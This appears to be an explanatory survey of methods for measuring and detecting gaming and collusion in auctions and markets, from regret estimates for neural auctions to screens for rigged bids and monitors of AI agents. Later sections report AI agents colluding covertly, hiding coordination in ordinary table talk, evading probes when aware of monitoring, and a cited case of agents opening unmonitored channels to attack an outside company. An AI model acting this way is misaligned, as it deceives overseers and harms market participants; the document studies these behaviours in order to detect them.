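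Measuring how exploitable an auction is becomes easier if you can rerun it in simulation. *A Data-Driven Metric of Incentive Compatibility* (2020) introduces an alternative to regret that requires only such simulations, and applies it to data from a major ad exchange and a major search engine.

### When a search finds nothing

Finding a profitable misreport proves that regret is at least as large as the gain from it, but a search that finds none may have missed one. If a bidder can choose among 1,000 bids for each of ten items, there are 10³⁰ possible reports, far too many to check.

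This is a particular problem for learned auctions. Economists don't know which strategyproof auction raises the most revenue, even with just two bidders and two items, so computer scientists train neural networks to run auctions. The network takes in the bids and outputs who gets each item and how much each bidder pays. In RegretNet, the 2019 design that started this line of work, training rewards revenue and penalizes regret.

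To estimate regret, researchers usually start from a random false report, make whichever small change most increases the bidder's profit, and repeat. The search can get stuck at a report that no small change improves, even if a very different one would earn much more, so researchers try several starting points. RegretNet's developers used 1,000, while those of RegretFormer, a later design, used one.

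*Bridging the Gap Between Estimated and True Regret* (You, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) uses a better search. It first looks for the best lie about each item separately, which takes only 10,000 tries for ten items, and then starts the usual search from those lies. The table shows the results for three bidders and ten items, each worth between 0 and 1 to each bidder.

| Learned auction | Regret with the original search | Regret with the better search | Revenue |
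|---|---|---|---|
| RegretNet | 0.0016 | 0.0016 | 5.54 |
| ALGnet | 0.0016 | 0.0047 | 5.55 |
| RegretFormer | 0.0052 | 0.3658 | 6.18 |

RegretFormer's regret was about 70 times the original figure. That regret is large for this auction, where three honest bidders could keep at most about 1.3 between them. The revenue figures assume honest bidding, so RegretFormer's apparent lead depends on bidders passing up large gains from lying.

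The ALGnet result holds even if one doesn't trust the new search, because the best lie about a *single* item gained 0.0022, more than the original search found when it could lie about all ten.

**Certificates** replace the search with a proof. In many neural networks, each unit either outputs zero or passes on its input, so the whole network is made up of many linear pieces. In *Certifying Strategyproof Auction Networks*, Curry, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) turned such a network into an integer program, a kind of problem for which software can find a solution and prove that none is better. Solving it gave them a bidder's true regret for a given set of values. The ordinary search had found only about 60 to 80 percent of that regret on average.

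The proofs are slow, averaging nearly three minutes each with two bidders and three items. Each proof also covers only one bidder and one set of true values, so even a thousand of them give no guarantee for values between those tested.

Guo, Liu and Conitzer (2026), in *Extending Myerson's Optimal Auctions to Correlated Bidders via Neural Network Interpolation*, can certify that an auction is strategyproof for all possible bids, but mainly when it sells a single item. They rely on Myerson's result that such an auction can be strategyproof only if a winner who raises her bid still wins. If a bidder would win at 6 but lose at 7, she has a reason to bid 6 when her value is 7. Software searches for such cases, and the researchers train the neural network further on any it finds. If violations remain, they raise the winner's price to the point above which she always wins, and she loses if her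 bid is below it.

With two bidders, the finished auctions came on average within 0.3 percent of an upper limit on revenue. The method works only with very small networks. When Guo and colleagues used it to make RegretNet fully strategyproof, simple auctions designed by hand sometimes earned more. They conclude that violations of strategyproofness had inflated the original RegretNet's revenue.

Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026) study why an auction rewards lying, which a certificate doesn't explain. In *Opening the Black Box of Neural Auction Mechanisms*, they identify features inside a trained auction network, strengthen or weaken them one at a time, and search again for profitable lies. This can show which features affect regret, but the search can still miss profitable lies.

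### Trained agents as test participants

Certificates cover only false reports, so to look for other exploits before launch, an operator can simulate the mechanism and train AI agents to profit from it. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) applied this approach to income tax. In its simulated economy, four or ten agents gather materials, trade and build houses over ten tax periods. The agents learn to get the most after-tax income for their effort, while an AI planner learns to set tax rates that improve social welfare.

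An earlier version of the paper, *The AI Economist* (2020), describes how some agents learned to earn a lot in one period and little in the next, though nobody had programmed them to. This reduces their total tax when the tax rate falls at high incomes. Suppose the tax is 30 percent on the first 50 of income and 10 percent on the rest. Someone who earns 50 in each of two periods pays 30 in total, while someone who earns 100 and then nothing pays 20. Despite the gaming, the planner's taxes did 12 percent better than those set by a standard economic formula at balancing equality and productivity in one four-agent version of the economy.

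Zheng and colleagues distinguish this behavior from tax evasion, which their agents couldn't attempt because the simulation had no way to hide income. Any such test can reveal only the exploits its agents are able to attempt. If the agents in a simulated auction can't open second accounts or pay each other, they will never discover false-name bids or a bidding ring. An operator should therefore let test agents do whatever real participants could do, including things the rules forbid.

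Language models can now play the participants in tests of a mechanism. In *Profit is the Red Team* (Wang, Politi and colleagues, 2026), a language model plays an opponent that is given no list of tricks. A program writes many versions of the opponent's instructions, has each version play against a fixed target agent, keeps the most profitable ones and repeats the process.

In one of the four games, two players divide 100 and each has costs of 30, so an equal split leaves each with 20. If they don't agree, both get nothing and pay nothing. Against six models, the opponent earned an average of 20 to 22 before the search and 39 to 65 after it. To earn 65, it had to take 95 of the 100, which left the target, GPT-OSS-120B, with a loss of 25 that it could have avoided by refusing. GPT-5.2 did best of the six but still made almost no profit. The opponents had discovered tactics such as deceptive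 commitments. When the researchers used the failures to write rules for the target agents, most of the attacks stopped working.

This experiment found weaknesses in the agents, not in the rules of the game. To test a mechanism, an operator could run the same search against competent, honest participants and then check whether the most profitable strategies defeat the mechanism's purpose. The check is needed because a strategy can also make money through good negotiation, so profit alone doesn't show gaming.

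### Finding the participants who game

Even an exact measure of regret doesn't identify which participants are misreporting. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg et al., 2024) studies this problem in US health insurance. The government pays private insurers according to the diagnoses they report, so an insurer can profit by reporting illnesses that its members don't have. This practice, called upcoding, costs taxpayers more than $12 billion a year. The government has no list of known cheats to learn from, and it doesn't know how strongly the consequences of cheating deter each insurer.

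In Chang and colleagues' model, each insurer reports the diagnosis rate *d* that maximizes

*R*(*d*) − λ*c*(*d* − *d*\*),

where *R* is the payment, *d*\* is the true rate among its members, and *c* is the cost of exaggerating. The number λ measures how strongly the insurer is deterred, so insurers with a low λ exaggerate most.

In the paper's example, the payment equals *d* and the cost is the square of the exaggeration, so the most profitable exaggeration is 1/(2λ). Insurer 1, with a λ of 10, adds 5 percentage points, while Insurer 2, with a λ of 30, adds only 1.7. But Insurer 1 has healthier members. Its true illness rate is 5 percent and it reports 10 percent, while Insurer 2's true rate is 12 percent and it reports 13.7. Ranking the two by reported rates would therefore put suspicion on Insurer 2, even though Insurer 1 exaggerates more.

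The government can't calculate λ because it doesn't know the true rates. Anomaly detection software, which looks for records unlike the rest, doesn't solve the problem because it may flag an honest insurer with unusual members and miss exaggeration that is small or widespread.

Chang and colleagues instead estimate what each insurer would have reported about the *same* people. They treat the choice of insurer like a treatment in a medical trial and estimate the effect of switching insurers, using a model trained to predict reported diagnoses from people's characteristics and their insurer. They prove that, under their assumptions, the insurer that would report more about the same people has the lower λ, so the method can rank insurers by λ but can't recover λ itself.

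To see how this treats a participant with unusual circumstances, suppose 4 percent of younger people and 14 percent of older people are truly ill. The table adds a third insurer, which is honest and has only older members.

| | Insurer 1 | Insurer 2 | Insurer 3 (honest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members who are older | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Reported rate, younger members | 9% | 5.7% | None |
| Reported rate, older members | 19% | 15.7% | 14% |
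| Reported rate, all members | 10% | 13.7% | 14% |

Among older members, Insurer 1 reports the highest rate and Insurer 3 the lowest, which is the correct order. The government can make this comparison without knowing any true rates. Comparing overall rates would be misleading, because Insurer 3 has the highest and would look like the worst offender.

The comparison clears Insurer 3 only because the data include its members' ages. Suppose its members are retired miners, 20 percent of whom are truly ill, and the data don't include occupations. Insurer 3 honestly reports 20 percent but ranks as the worst offender, because Insurer 1 reports less for its older members. If the data do include occupations but no other insurer covers miners, Insurer 3 can't be compared with anyone, and the ranking depends on how the model extrapolates.

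The method therefore assumes that the data accurately record everything that affects both who insures a person and whether that person gets the diagnosis, and that any insurer could have any kind of member. It also assumes that:

- all insurers face the same payment formula and the same costs of exaggerating, apart from λ;
- higher reported rates bring higher payments, but the cost of exaggerating eventually outgrows the extra payment;
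- gaming explains any difference that remains between insurers with similar members.

The last of these is hard to accept in medicine, because an insurer that screens its members more carefully will find more real illness. A ranking also puts someone first even if everyone is honest.

Chang and colleagues tested the method on 20 simulated participants, with data that met the causal assumptions. When the participants' populations differed strongly, auditing the top seven in the ranking caught an average of 86 percent of the five worst offenders. An anomaly detector caught 52 percent, and choosing seven at random would catch 35 percent. When the populations were alike, the method did no better than the anomaly detector, though some other causal methods still outperformed the detector.

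Their case study offers much weaker evidence. Private insurers' data are hard to get, so they used government records of 37,893 people on Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. They ranked states by how readily healthcare providers diagnosed diabetes, then compared that ranking with 104 statistics about each state's healthcare. Four of the five strongest positive correlations involved for-profit providers, which researchers already suspected of more upcoding. But the strongest correlation was only 0.29, with a *p*-value of 0.036, and chance would produce about four correlations that strong among 104. A state also contains many decision-makers, and nobody knows the true ranking. The method also adjusted for the previous year's diagnoses. If providers had exaggerated those too, their patients would have looked sicker than they were, which could have hidden some of the gaming.

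Chang and colleagues recommend running the method alongside existing audits, without acting on its results, before adopting it. It is best used as a screen that helps auditors decide where to look.

Operators of AI agents can often compare them more fairly by controlling which agent gets which work. A company that pays agents to close customers' requests could assign the requests at random, or give several agents copies of the same ones. If one agent then closed far more requests than the rest, differences between customers would no longer explain it. That agent might still be better at the job rather than gaming the payment rule, so the company would have to check whether the customers' problems were solved.

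## Statistical tests for collusion in bids and prices

Comparing agents with one another can expose one that games the mechanism alone, but it fails when they collude. If all five sellers in a market raise their prices together, none of them stands out. An investigator then needs another standard, such as the price competition would have produced, the price that would have earned each seller the most, or how independent bidders' bids normally vary. Failing such a test warrants further investigation but doesn't prove collusion.

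### Comparing prices with a competitive benchmark

A price-level test compares the prices in a market with those that competition would have produced. This was easy in Calvano and colleagues' simulated market because they had set the costs and demand. In a real market, the investigator has to estimate each seller's supply costs, how many customers a seller would lose by charging more, and what else was affecting demand at the time. An error in any of these estimates changes the competitive price used for comparison.

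Hespanhol and Aswani (2020), in *Hypothesis Testing Approach to Detecting Collusion in Competitive Environments*, show how much a regulator has to know or assume. Their test for two competing firms works as follows:

1. The regulator records both firms' prices in each period, along with any outside shock to demand.
2. It assumes a general formula for demand and chooses the numbers in it that make the observed prices look as competitive as possible.
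3. It measures how far the prices in each period still are from competitive ones. Firms make mistakes, so the test allows some error, but the regulator has to know the general shape of the distribution of errors.
4. If the remaining errors don't have that shape, the regulator rejects the idea that the firms are competing.

In simulations with 10 to 500 periods of data, the test cleared competing firms every time. It also flagged firms that maximized their joint profit, except when it had only 10 periods of data. But Hespanhol and Aswani report only one trial per sample size, the simulated firms had no production costs, and the regulator's demand formula had the right form. If the formula were wrong, competing firms' prices could look collusive.

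Even with a perfect benchmark, high prices can have causes other than collusion. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) cites Peter Diamond's result that if shoppers have to make even a small effort to learn each price, every firm may charge the monopoly price without coordinating. In other markets, such as Agrawal and colleagues' metal market, the benchmark is a wide range of prices.

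### Regret audits

Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose an audit that doesn't need a benchmark price. A seller in a cartel keeps its price high even though it could make more profit right now by undercutting its rivals, and an auditor can estimate how much more.

The measure is calibrated regret, which is the most the seller could have gained by replacing each price it charged with another throughout, for instance every 0.60 with 0.52 and every 0.30 with 0.35:

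calibrated regret = max over σ of (1/*T*) Σₜ [(σ(*p*ₜ) − *c*) *x*ₜ(σ(*p*ₜ)) − (*p*ₜ − *c*) *x*ₜ(*p*ₜ)].

Here *T* is the number of rounds, *p*ₜ is the price the seller charged in round *t*, *c* is its cost per unit, and *x*ₜ(*p*) is how much it would have sold in that round at price *p*. The rule σ gives the replacement for each price.

In Hartline and colleagues' example, two sellers have costs of 0.10 and 0.20. Each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1 and buys the better deal, if either is worth its price. Competing sellers would charge about 0.50 and 0.55, while colluding sellers might charge 0.60 and 0.66. The table shows the first seller's average profit per buyer, calculated from these figures.

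| Prices of the two sellers | First seller's profit | Most it could earn by changing its price | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.55 (competing) | 0.160 | 0.160 | About 0 |
| 0.60 and 0.66 (colluding) | 0.171 | 0.177, by charging 0.52 | 0.006 |

If every seller's regret shrinks toward zero, prices settle into a pattern where no seller could gain by changing a price in a single round. Prices that stay high only because sellers fear later punishment don't fit that pattern, since each seller would gain by undercutting the others now. Sellers' prices can still move together for legitimate reasons, as when all the hotels in a business district charge more on weekdays.

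This reasoning works for the price competition that Hartline and colleagues study, but not for every mechanism. In a bidding ring in a second-price auction, the winner bids its true value while its partner stays out. Neither could have earned more with a different bid, so both have zero regret, even though the seller is paid less.

Sellers that price badly without colluding also fail the audit. An auditor who knows the sellers' costs therefore doesn't have to decide whether Q-learning programs that set high prices are colluding or have just learned poorly. Hartline and colleagues consider this standard fair because pricing algorithms that meet it already exist.

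The auditor has to estimate what the seller would have sold at prices it didn't charge. In every round, the seller therefore records the probability that its program would choose each possible price, the price chosen, and the quantity sold. The auditor then gives more weight to sales at prices the program rarely chose. If the program charges 0.60 one time in ten, each sale at 0.60 counts as ten, to make up for the nine rounds in ten when the program charged a different price.

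This method works only if the program sometimes tries every price, and the method can need a huge amount of data. Suppose there are ten possible prices up to 1, the program tries each at least 1 percent of the time, and the regulator's target for regret is 0.01. Hartline and colleagues' formula then guarantees 95 percent reliability after about 170 billion rounds in the worst case. Because it can need so much data, the method suits online markets with very frequent sales better than, say, a city's construction contracts.

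Best-in-hindsight regret is simpler than calibrated regret, but it can miss a profitable price change. It compares the seller's profit with what it would have earned by charging one fixed price throughout. Suppose the first seller can recognize buyers who value both products at 0.50 or less. It charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66, the same as its partner. This earns about 0.178 per buyer, more than the 0.177 from the best single price, so the seller has no best-in-hindsight regret. But it would earn more on average by charging 0.60 to the buyers it charges 0.66. Calibrated regret reveals this because it considers each price separately.

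In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025) show that the simpler measure, best-in-hindsight regret, can fail even when neither seller has private information. Many common learning programs mostly charge whichever price would have earned the most so far. A rival can lead such a program to charge high prices in a large share of the rounds. Both sellers then earn more than they would by competing, yet both have almost no best-in-hindsight regret.

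Another seller can lead a program with low calibrated regret to charge high prices, but that seller will have high calibrated regret. A regulator therefore has to audit every seller in the market.

The 2025 version of the audit no longer requires a seller to try every price. A shop may have ordinary reasons to charge 2.99 and never 3.00. For an untried price, the auditor assumes the highest sales the data allow. People don't buy more when the price goes up, so the auditor uses sales at the closest lower price the seller tried. If the seller never tried a lower price, the auditor assumes everyone would have bought.

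This concession is small. A seller can skip 3.00 if it charges 2.99, but it can't leave large gaps between the prices it tries. Suppose the first seller charges 0.50, sells to 40 percent of buyers and earns 0.16 per buyer, but never tries 0.55. The auditor has to assume that 0.55 would also have sold to 40 percent and earned 0.18. The seller's estimated regret is then at least 0.02, more than three times the regret the table shows for colluding.

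The regulator usually doesn't know a seller's exact cost, so the audit uses whichever cost in a plausible range makes the seller look best. A colluding seller can therefore pass if its prices would be reasonable for a seller with higher costs in that range.

Hartline and colleagues showed that the result of a regret audit can depend on the cost the regulator assumes, using two Q-learning programs in the same market. Over a million rounds, the programs mostly settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost of 0.10, but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, the seller would fail if the regulator knew its cost and pass if the regulator considered 0.30 plausible. No one had entered a false cost, since the program had the true one throughout. Hartline and colleagues recommend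 investigating what costs are reasonable in the market, and suggest that regulators could require pricing software from outside suppliers to log the cost its user enters. A regret audit therefore needs no benchmark price, but it still depends on the seller's cost, which is one of the main inputs to that price.

Chassang and Ortner would build a similar test into the pricing software. Their "pricing wrapper" normally follows a pricing AI's recommendations but overrides them when past results show that another price would earn more. The regulator doesn't have to understand the AI, but the mathematical guarantee applies only in the long run, and nobody yet knows how long that would be in practice.

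Both the wrapper and the audit also treat immediate profit as a competitive firm's only goal. A new firm may charge very little to build up its business, and a firm with a full order book may charge more because extra work would raise its later costs. Either could show regret without colluding.

### Bids that move together

Regret audits and many price-level tests examine one participant at a time. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a kind of coordination that no test of a single bidder's record can detect.

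Suppose two bidders in a first-price auction each bid 4 half the time and 6 half the time, and public information doesn't explain the variation. The seller's revenue depends on how the two bids are related.

| Relationship | Pairs of bids | Average winning bid |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4 and 4, 4 and 6, 6 and 4, 6 and 6, equally often | 5.5 |
| Always the same | 4 and 4, or 6 and 6 | 5 |
| Always opposite | 4 and 6, or 6 and 4 | 6 |

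When the two bidders submit matching bids, the seller loses 0.5 per auction, but each bidder still bids 4 half the time and 6 half the time. If a test of one bidder's record wrongly flags 5 percent of honest bidders, it will also flag only 5 percent of these coordinated ones, however much data it uses, so it has no statistical power to detect the coordination. Comparing the two bidders' records would quickly reveal the pattern.

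The result has limits. If whatever links the bidders carries over from one auction to the next, each bidder's own bids rise and fall in runs, which a test can look for. The coordinated bidders may also gain nothing if their rivals bid predictably, because bidding alike then makes them win less often.

Some methods of detecting algorithmic collusion do more than compare one agent's prices with a benchmark. Calvano and colleagues also forced one program to cut its price and measured the other's response, and Hespanhol and Aswani's test uses both firms' prices. Xu and colleagues are therefore too sweeping when they write that every detection method they know of compares a single agent's prices with a benchmark.

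**Agents that share a model.** Two companies may use the same language model without knowing it, and the model may raise or lower their bids together. To measure this, Xu and colleagues gave each of 20 models from 19 developers three different prompts, making 60 agents that all bid on the same 200 simulated orders. They removed the part of each bid that the order's features could predict and calculated how closely the remainders moved together.

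The unexplained bids of pairs of agents running on the same model had an average correlation of 0.053 (95 percent confidence interval 0.030 to 0.078). Pairs running on different models had a correlation of 0.0001. The link seems to come from sharing a model rather than from a general similarity between language models. But it is very weak, since one agent's unexplained bids account for only about 0.3 percent of the variation in the other's. It also differed between developers and was negative for one of them. Most of the models were small or old, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

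These figures come from runs at a temperature of 0.3. Temperature controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words. The correlation was smaller at higher temperatures and about zero at 1.0. An operator could therefore weaken the correlation by requiring a higher temperature, though the agents' bids would also become more erratic.

**Honest bidders on Ethereum.** A cross-bidder test needs a threshold above which a correlation counts as suspicious. If honest bids were independent after accounting for public data, even a small correlation would stand out in a large enough sample. Xu and colleagues checked this assumption using data from a live market. On the Ethereum blockchain, companies called builders assemble blocks of transactions and bid to have their block added to the chain. The data covered 24 days, 39 builders and 77,684 bids.

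The builders' bids were far more correlated than independent bids would be. Xu and colleagues first removed pairs of builders known to have the same operator. Among the remaining pairs, a screen would have to ignore any correlation below 0.81 to keep false alarms to 5 percent. The threshold fell to 0.50 when they also removed pairs that submitted bids at almost the same time, which may mean that they share equipment. Sampling error alone would require a threshold of only about 0.026.

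More data didn't solve the problem. Among 55 pairs that had met in at least 3,000 auctions, using thirty times as many auctions reduced the correlation that could arise by chance from 0.153 to 0.028, but the cutoff for the top 5 percent of pairs fell only from 0.910 to 0.893.

A screen that can't flag correlations below 0.50 leaves room for costly collusion. Xu and colleagues estimate that five bidders coordinating at about that level could cost sellers 4.6 percent of their revenue. The link between agents on the same language model was only about a tenth as strong as the lowest threshold, so this screen would miss it entirely. (The builders don't use language models to bid, so combining the two results is only a rough guide to what would happen in a market of AI agents.)

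The threshold also depends on treating the remaining pairs as honest. Xu and colleagues had no evidence of a common operator for those pairs, but some may still have colluded. If so, their correlations would have raised the threshold and made the screen look less useful than it is.

A regret audit lenient enough to pass honest bidders whose bids contain random errors would also pass the coordinated bidders. The coordinated bidders do have some calibrated regret, because each could gain by bidding differently, but the honest bidders have regret too. In one set of simulations, with values between 0 and 1, independent bidders had a regret of about 0.008, while strongly coordinated bidders with the same individual bids had a regret of only about 0.002. The coordinated bidders had less regret because bidding too high is less wasteful when a rival is also bidding too high.

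This criticism applies only if the unexplained variation in honest bids consists of errors. If it comes from useful private information, honest bidders may have almost no regret, and a strict audit might distinguish them from coordinated ones. Xu and colleagues found the same result in every simulation they ran but haven't proved that it always holds. A regulator could insist on very low regret, as Hartline and colleagues intend, but would then fail many honest bidders who make random errors.

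### Counting independent bidders

Some Ethereum operators lawfully bid under several names. Five pairs of identities, each run by a single operator, had correlations of up to 0.992 and almost never outbid each other. A screen for collusion would flag these pairs first. Xu and colleagues know of no statistic that distinguishes them from colluding bidders, so they propose that regulators count the independent decision-makers in a market.

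On one day, 40 bidding identities belonged to only 23 known or apparent operators. Xu and colleagues measured concentration with the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squares of the participants' shares of leading bids. A higher index means less competition. When they counted identities, the index was 0.066, about what 15 equal bidders would produce. When they counted operators, it was 0.228, which is what between four and five equal bidders would produce.

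Correlated bids help show which builders share an operator. A correlation threshold of 0.80 flagged 23 of the 24 builder pairs known to share an operator, along with about 5 percent of the other pairs. However, those 24 pairs came from only six operators, and outside records identified only half of the builders. One of the two sources of those records could identify a builder only through auctions it had won. Grouping builders by their bids alone was also unreliable, and at one setting it merged two separate operators.

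By counting operators, a seller who sees 40 names can learn that the auction has far fewer separate bidders, without having to prove a conspiracy. The count doesn't show whether those bidders compete with each other.

### Screens for rigged bids

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some tests of bidding data have statistical power. In *Robust Screens for Non-Competitive Bidding in Procurement Auctions*, Chassang, Kawai and colleagues (2021) developed tests that compare each firm's bids with its rivals', using data from about 7,100 city and 78,000 national auctions for public works in Japan. In these auctions, the lowest bid wins and the government pays that amount.

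In the bidding data, many losing bids were fairly close to the winning bid, but surprisingly few were very close. A winner with no close rival could have asked for more and still won. If that happens regularly, a competing firm should notice and raise its bids. A cartel has a reason to leave a gap, because the firms that have agreed to lose don't want to win by accident.

The data also suggested that firms were passing up profitable price cuts. If a single firm in the city auctions had lowered its bids by 2 percent, it would have won about 4.5 times as often. The cut would have raised its profit unless its margin was below about 2.6 percent of its bid.

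Chassang and colleagues use such missed opportunities to calculate the smallest share of auctions that must have been uncompetitive to explain the bids. They don't need to know the firms' costs or what each firm knew about its rivals, but they assume that winning one contract doesn't change a firm's later costs, which could be false for a builder with limited staff. Avoiding most other assumptions makes the tests weaker, so some cartels will pass them.

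Evidence from known cartels supports the screen. Japan's competition authority investigated four groups of firms that appear in the national data. The gap disappeared in three groups after the investigation began, but remained in the fourth, which supplied prestressed concrete. Those firms had at first denied the charges, and they seem to have continued colluding for some time.

Chassang and Kawai (2025), in *Collusion in Public Procurement*, describe two other screens that rely on close contests:

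- **Repeated bidding.** In some Japanese auctions, the government keeps its maximum price secret and asks for new bids if all the first ones exceed it. When the two lowest bids are nearly tied, either firm should have about an even chance of being lowest the second time. In fact, the same firm was lowest again more than 95 percent of the time. The second and third firms changed places about half the time, as one would expect if neither was trying to win.
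- **Narrow winners and losers.** A firm that already holds a contract may win again because its costs are lower, so repeated wins don't prove collusion. But when two competing bids are almost equal, the current supplier should win only about half the time. In the 1980s, dairies around Cincinnati, Ohio, agreed to let each school district's current supplier win. Among close bids there, about three quarters or more of the winners were current suppliers, compared with about a fifth of the losers. Elsewhere in Ohio, narrow winners and losers were about equally likely to be current suppliers.

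These screens detect particular ways of colluding. The missing-bids screen would probably not catch the coordination that Xu and colleagues describe, because bidders who move together produce more close bids, not fewer. Its reasoning also doesn't apply to a second-price auction, where a winner can't improve its price by changing its own bid. An operator therefore has to choose a screen that suits the auction's rules and the suspected kind of agreement.

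Colluding firms may also change their behavior to pass a test. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) proved that tests that competitive firms almost always pass create no new opportunities for collusion, even when cartels adapt, and in some settings make collusion impossible. However, a field experiment by Kawai and Nakabayashi suggests that adapting can be enough to escape detection. After they intervened with firms whose bids had looked rigged, the firms' new bids passed the test, but other evidence suggested that the firms were still colluding and had started to hide it. Bids made before firms know about a test are therefore better evidence than bids made afterward.

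## Reading agents' messages, reasoning and internal signals

Records of bids and prices can show that participants act in step, but not whether they made an agreement, learned to coordinate or run on the same model. A monitor may be able to find the reason by reading what the agents write. Agrawal and colleagues, for example, had a model score their sellers' private reasoning. If the operator runs the agents itself, a monitor can also read their activations, the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output.

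Agents' messages, reasoning and internal signals are the most direct evidence of intent a monitor can get. But agents can discuss a plan and never carry it out, or coordinate without discussing it.

### Comparing talk with action

*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) compares what AI agents say with what they do by giving teams of them cooperative tasks with a known objective. In the main task, six agents divide up software jobs such as writing, testing and reviewing code. A job can be harder for some agents than for others, depending on their skills. The agents first discuss who should do what, and then each picks a job. The team's score is the sum of the agents' rewards.

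Because the researchers wrote the scoring formula, they can calculate how much a coalition costs the team. They count a group of two or more agents as collusive if

*F*(normal operation) − *F*(coalition's choices, everyone else as before) ≥ Δ,

where *F* is the team's score and Δ is the smallest loss that matters.

A loss doesn't show who benefited, so they also calculate a "coalition advantage", which is the outsiders' average regret (what each could have gained by picking a different job) minus the members' average regret. If outsiders could each have earned 5 more and members only 1 more, the advantage is 4.

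Separately, a language model reads the messages and scores them from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 5 (collusion is central to the discussion).

The researchers then opened a private channel between two randomly chosen agents, without telling them to collude or hinting that they should. The paper's first version, from February 2026, covered six models. A later revision covered 19, with ten matched pairs of runs for each, and repeated the test on GPT-4.1 mini with 50 pairs.

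| Effect of adding a private channel | Change in judge's score | Change in coalition advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 19 models | +0.51 (0.35 to 0.71) | +0.31 (−0.52 to 1.19) |
| GPT-4.1 mini | +0.13 (−0.01 to 0.26) | +2.18 (0.07 to 4.30) |

The ranges are 95 percent confidence intervals. Across the 19 models, the channel reliably changed what agents said but had no reliable effect on their gains. The change in what they said was small, since a full point on the judge's scale separates "no evidence" from "very weak hints". Some of it may come from the judge treating privacy as suspicious, because the scale lists secrecy as a sign of strong collusion.

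GPT-4.1 mini gained from the channel. But the researchers chose it for the longer test because it had stood out in the first ten runs, so luck may have inflated the result. Larger models tended to gain less than smaller ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 had a low coalition advantage in every setting, even when instructed to collude.

### Four combinations

Talk and action can each be innocent or collusive. The table shows where the first version of the paper placed its six models.

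| | Ordinary actions | Collusive actions |
|---|---|---|
| **Innocent talk** | No collusion | Hidden collusion: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini |
| **Collusive talk** | Attempted collusion: Kimi K2 Instruct, Kimi K2 Thinking | Direct collusion: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o mini |

With ten runs per model, these labels are tentative. The combinations themselves are more useful than the question of which model belongs where.

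Nakamura and colleagues call **attempted collusion** "collusion on paper". In one private conversation, an agent running Kimi K2 told its partner that it would publicly claim a job so that a third agent would switch to a different one. But the Kimi pairs gained little. The researchers checked whether the better jobs had already been taken, but even pairs that chose first left better jobs untaken. The agents may have been bad at colluding rather than reluctant to do it.

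More alarming talk didn't bring larger gains either. Kimi K2 Instruct pairs gained more when the researchers told them only to maximize their joint reward than when the instructions also called for deception and manipulation. In the revised paper's figures, persuasion tactics, such as claiming to be the organizer, lowered the coalition's average regret in only 13 of 27 comparisons. These figures don't support the first version's conclusion that such tactics helped coalitions in most team structures.

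Coalition advantage can't distinguish hidden collusion from innocent coordination. Two agents with an extra channel know more about each other's plans, so they can avoid picking the same job and do better than the rest without meaning any harm. Gemini's messages gave the judge little evidence, because they mostly named a job and gave a short reason for taking it.

Failed attempts can still matter, because the same plan may do more damage elsewhere. In a simulated hospital, researchers told some coalitions to lower the team's score or to favor their own members. Coalitions that included the agent in charge of shared supplies reliably succeeded, while those made up of ordinary departments often failed.

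Three people rated 36 of the conversations, and the judge agreed with their consensus about as well as an individual rater did. But the raters agreed with each other much less about whether agents planned to manipulate others (0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about whether collusion had occurred (0.76).

Reading the private channel can also disrupt a coalition. When a monitor posted evidence of private deals on the public message board, the advantage of pairs instructed to collude fell from 3.80 to 0.42 over 40 matched runs. This works only on channels the operator knows about. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, confined to closed-off test environments, used a flaw in a software installer to open unmonitored channels and then coordinated attacks on an outside company,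 Hugging Face.

### Signals hidden in ordinary words

Even a complete transcript may not reveal that agents are coordinating. In one test environment where agents colluded without being told to, Rose and colleagues found that the agents put their coordination into words in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes.

They therefore looked at the agents' activations. In their training data, four agents sit on a committee, and in half of the runs some of them are told to secretly steer the vote. They fitted a probe, a simple formula that turns an agent's activations into a suspicion score, and combined the four agents' scores, for example by taking the highest or comparing the top two with the rest.

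In the hardest test, a game of blackjack, one agent counted cards and signaled the count to a partner through ordinary table talk, using a code they had invented beforehand. Language models that read the transcripts couldn't tell these games from honest ones unless they had seen examples of similar codes. Claude Sonnet, given examples of the committee collusion instead, caught 11 of 20 collusive games. The best method of combining the probe scores reached an AUROC of 0.99 to 1.00 on each of four models.

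AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen collusive case a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

However, no single way of combining the scores was best on every task, so an operator choosing one in advance might do worse. The probes also carried over only partly to environments where agents colluded without instructions. They may partly detect instructions to collude, which real colluders may not have. Rose and colleagues cite a follow-up in which the colluding agents knew they were monitored. The probes still ranked most cases correctly, but the share of collusion they caught at a fixed threshold could fall sharply.

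### Agents that exchange vectors

Agents can communicate without words by passing a vector, a list of numbers from inside one agent's network, directly into another agent's input. *Beyond the Transcript* (Kaur, Chari and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that this uses 50 to 80 percent fewer tokens than text and runs three to seven times faster, so operators have ordinary reasons to allow it. When agents communicate this way, a transcript still records their actions but omits their messages to each other.

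Kaur and colleagues built a monitor for these vectors and tested it in simulated auctions, in which a cartel tried to keep bids low. The monitor learns what normal communication looks like, without any examples of collusion, and then puts each exchange through three checks:

1. How unusual is the vector? The monitor measures how far each number in it lies from the normal average for that kind of task.
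2. Does the vector change the receiver's bid? The monitor compares the receiver's likely bids with those from a matched run, preferably one that blocked the vector.
3. Does the vector contain unfamiliar features? A second network has learned to rebuild normal vectors from a small set of features, so it does badly on a strange one.

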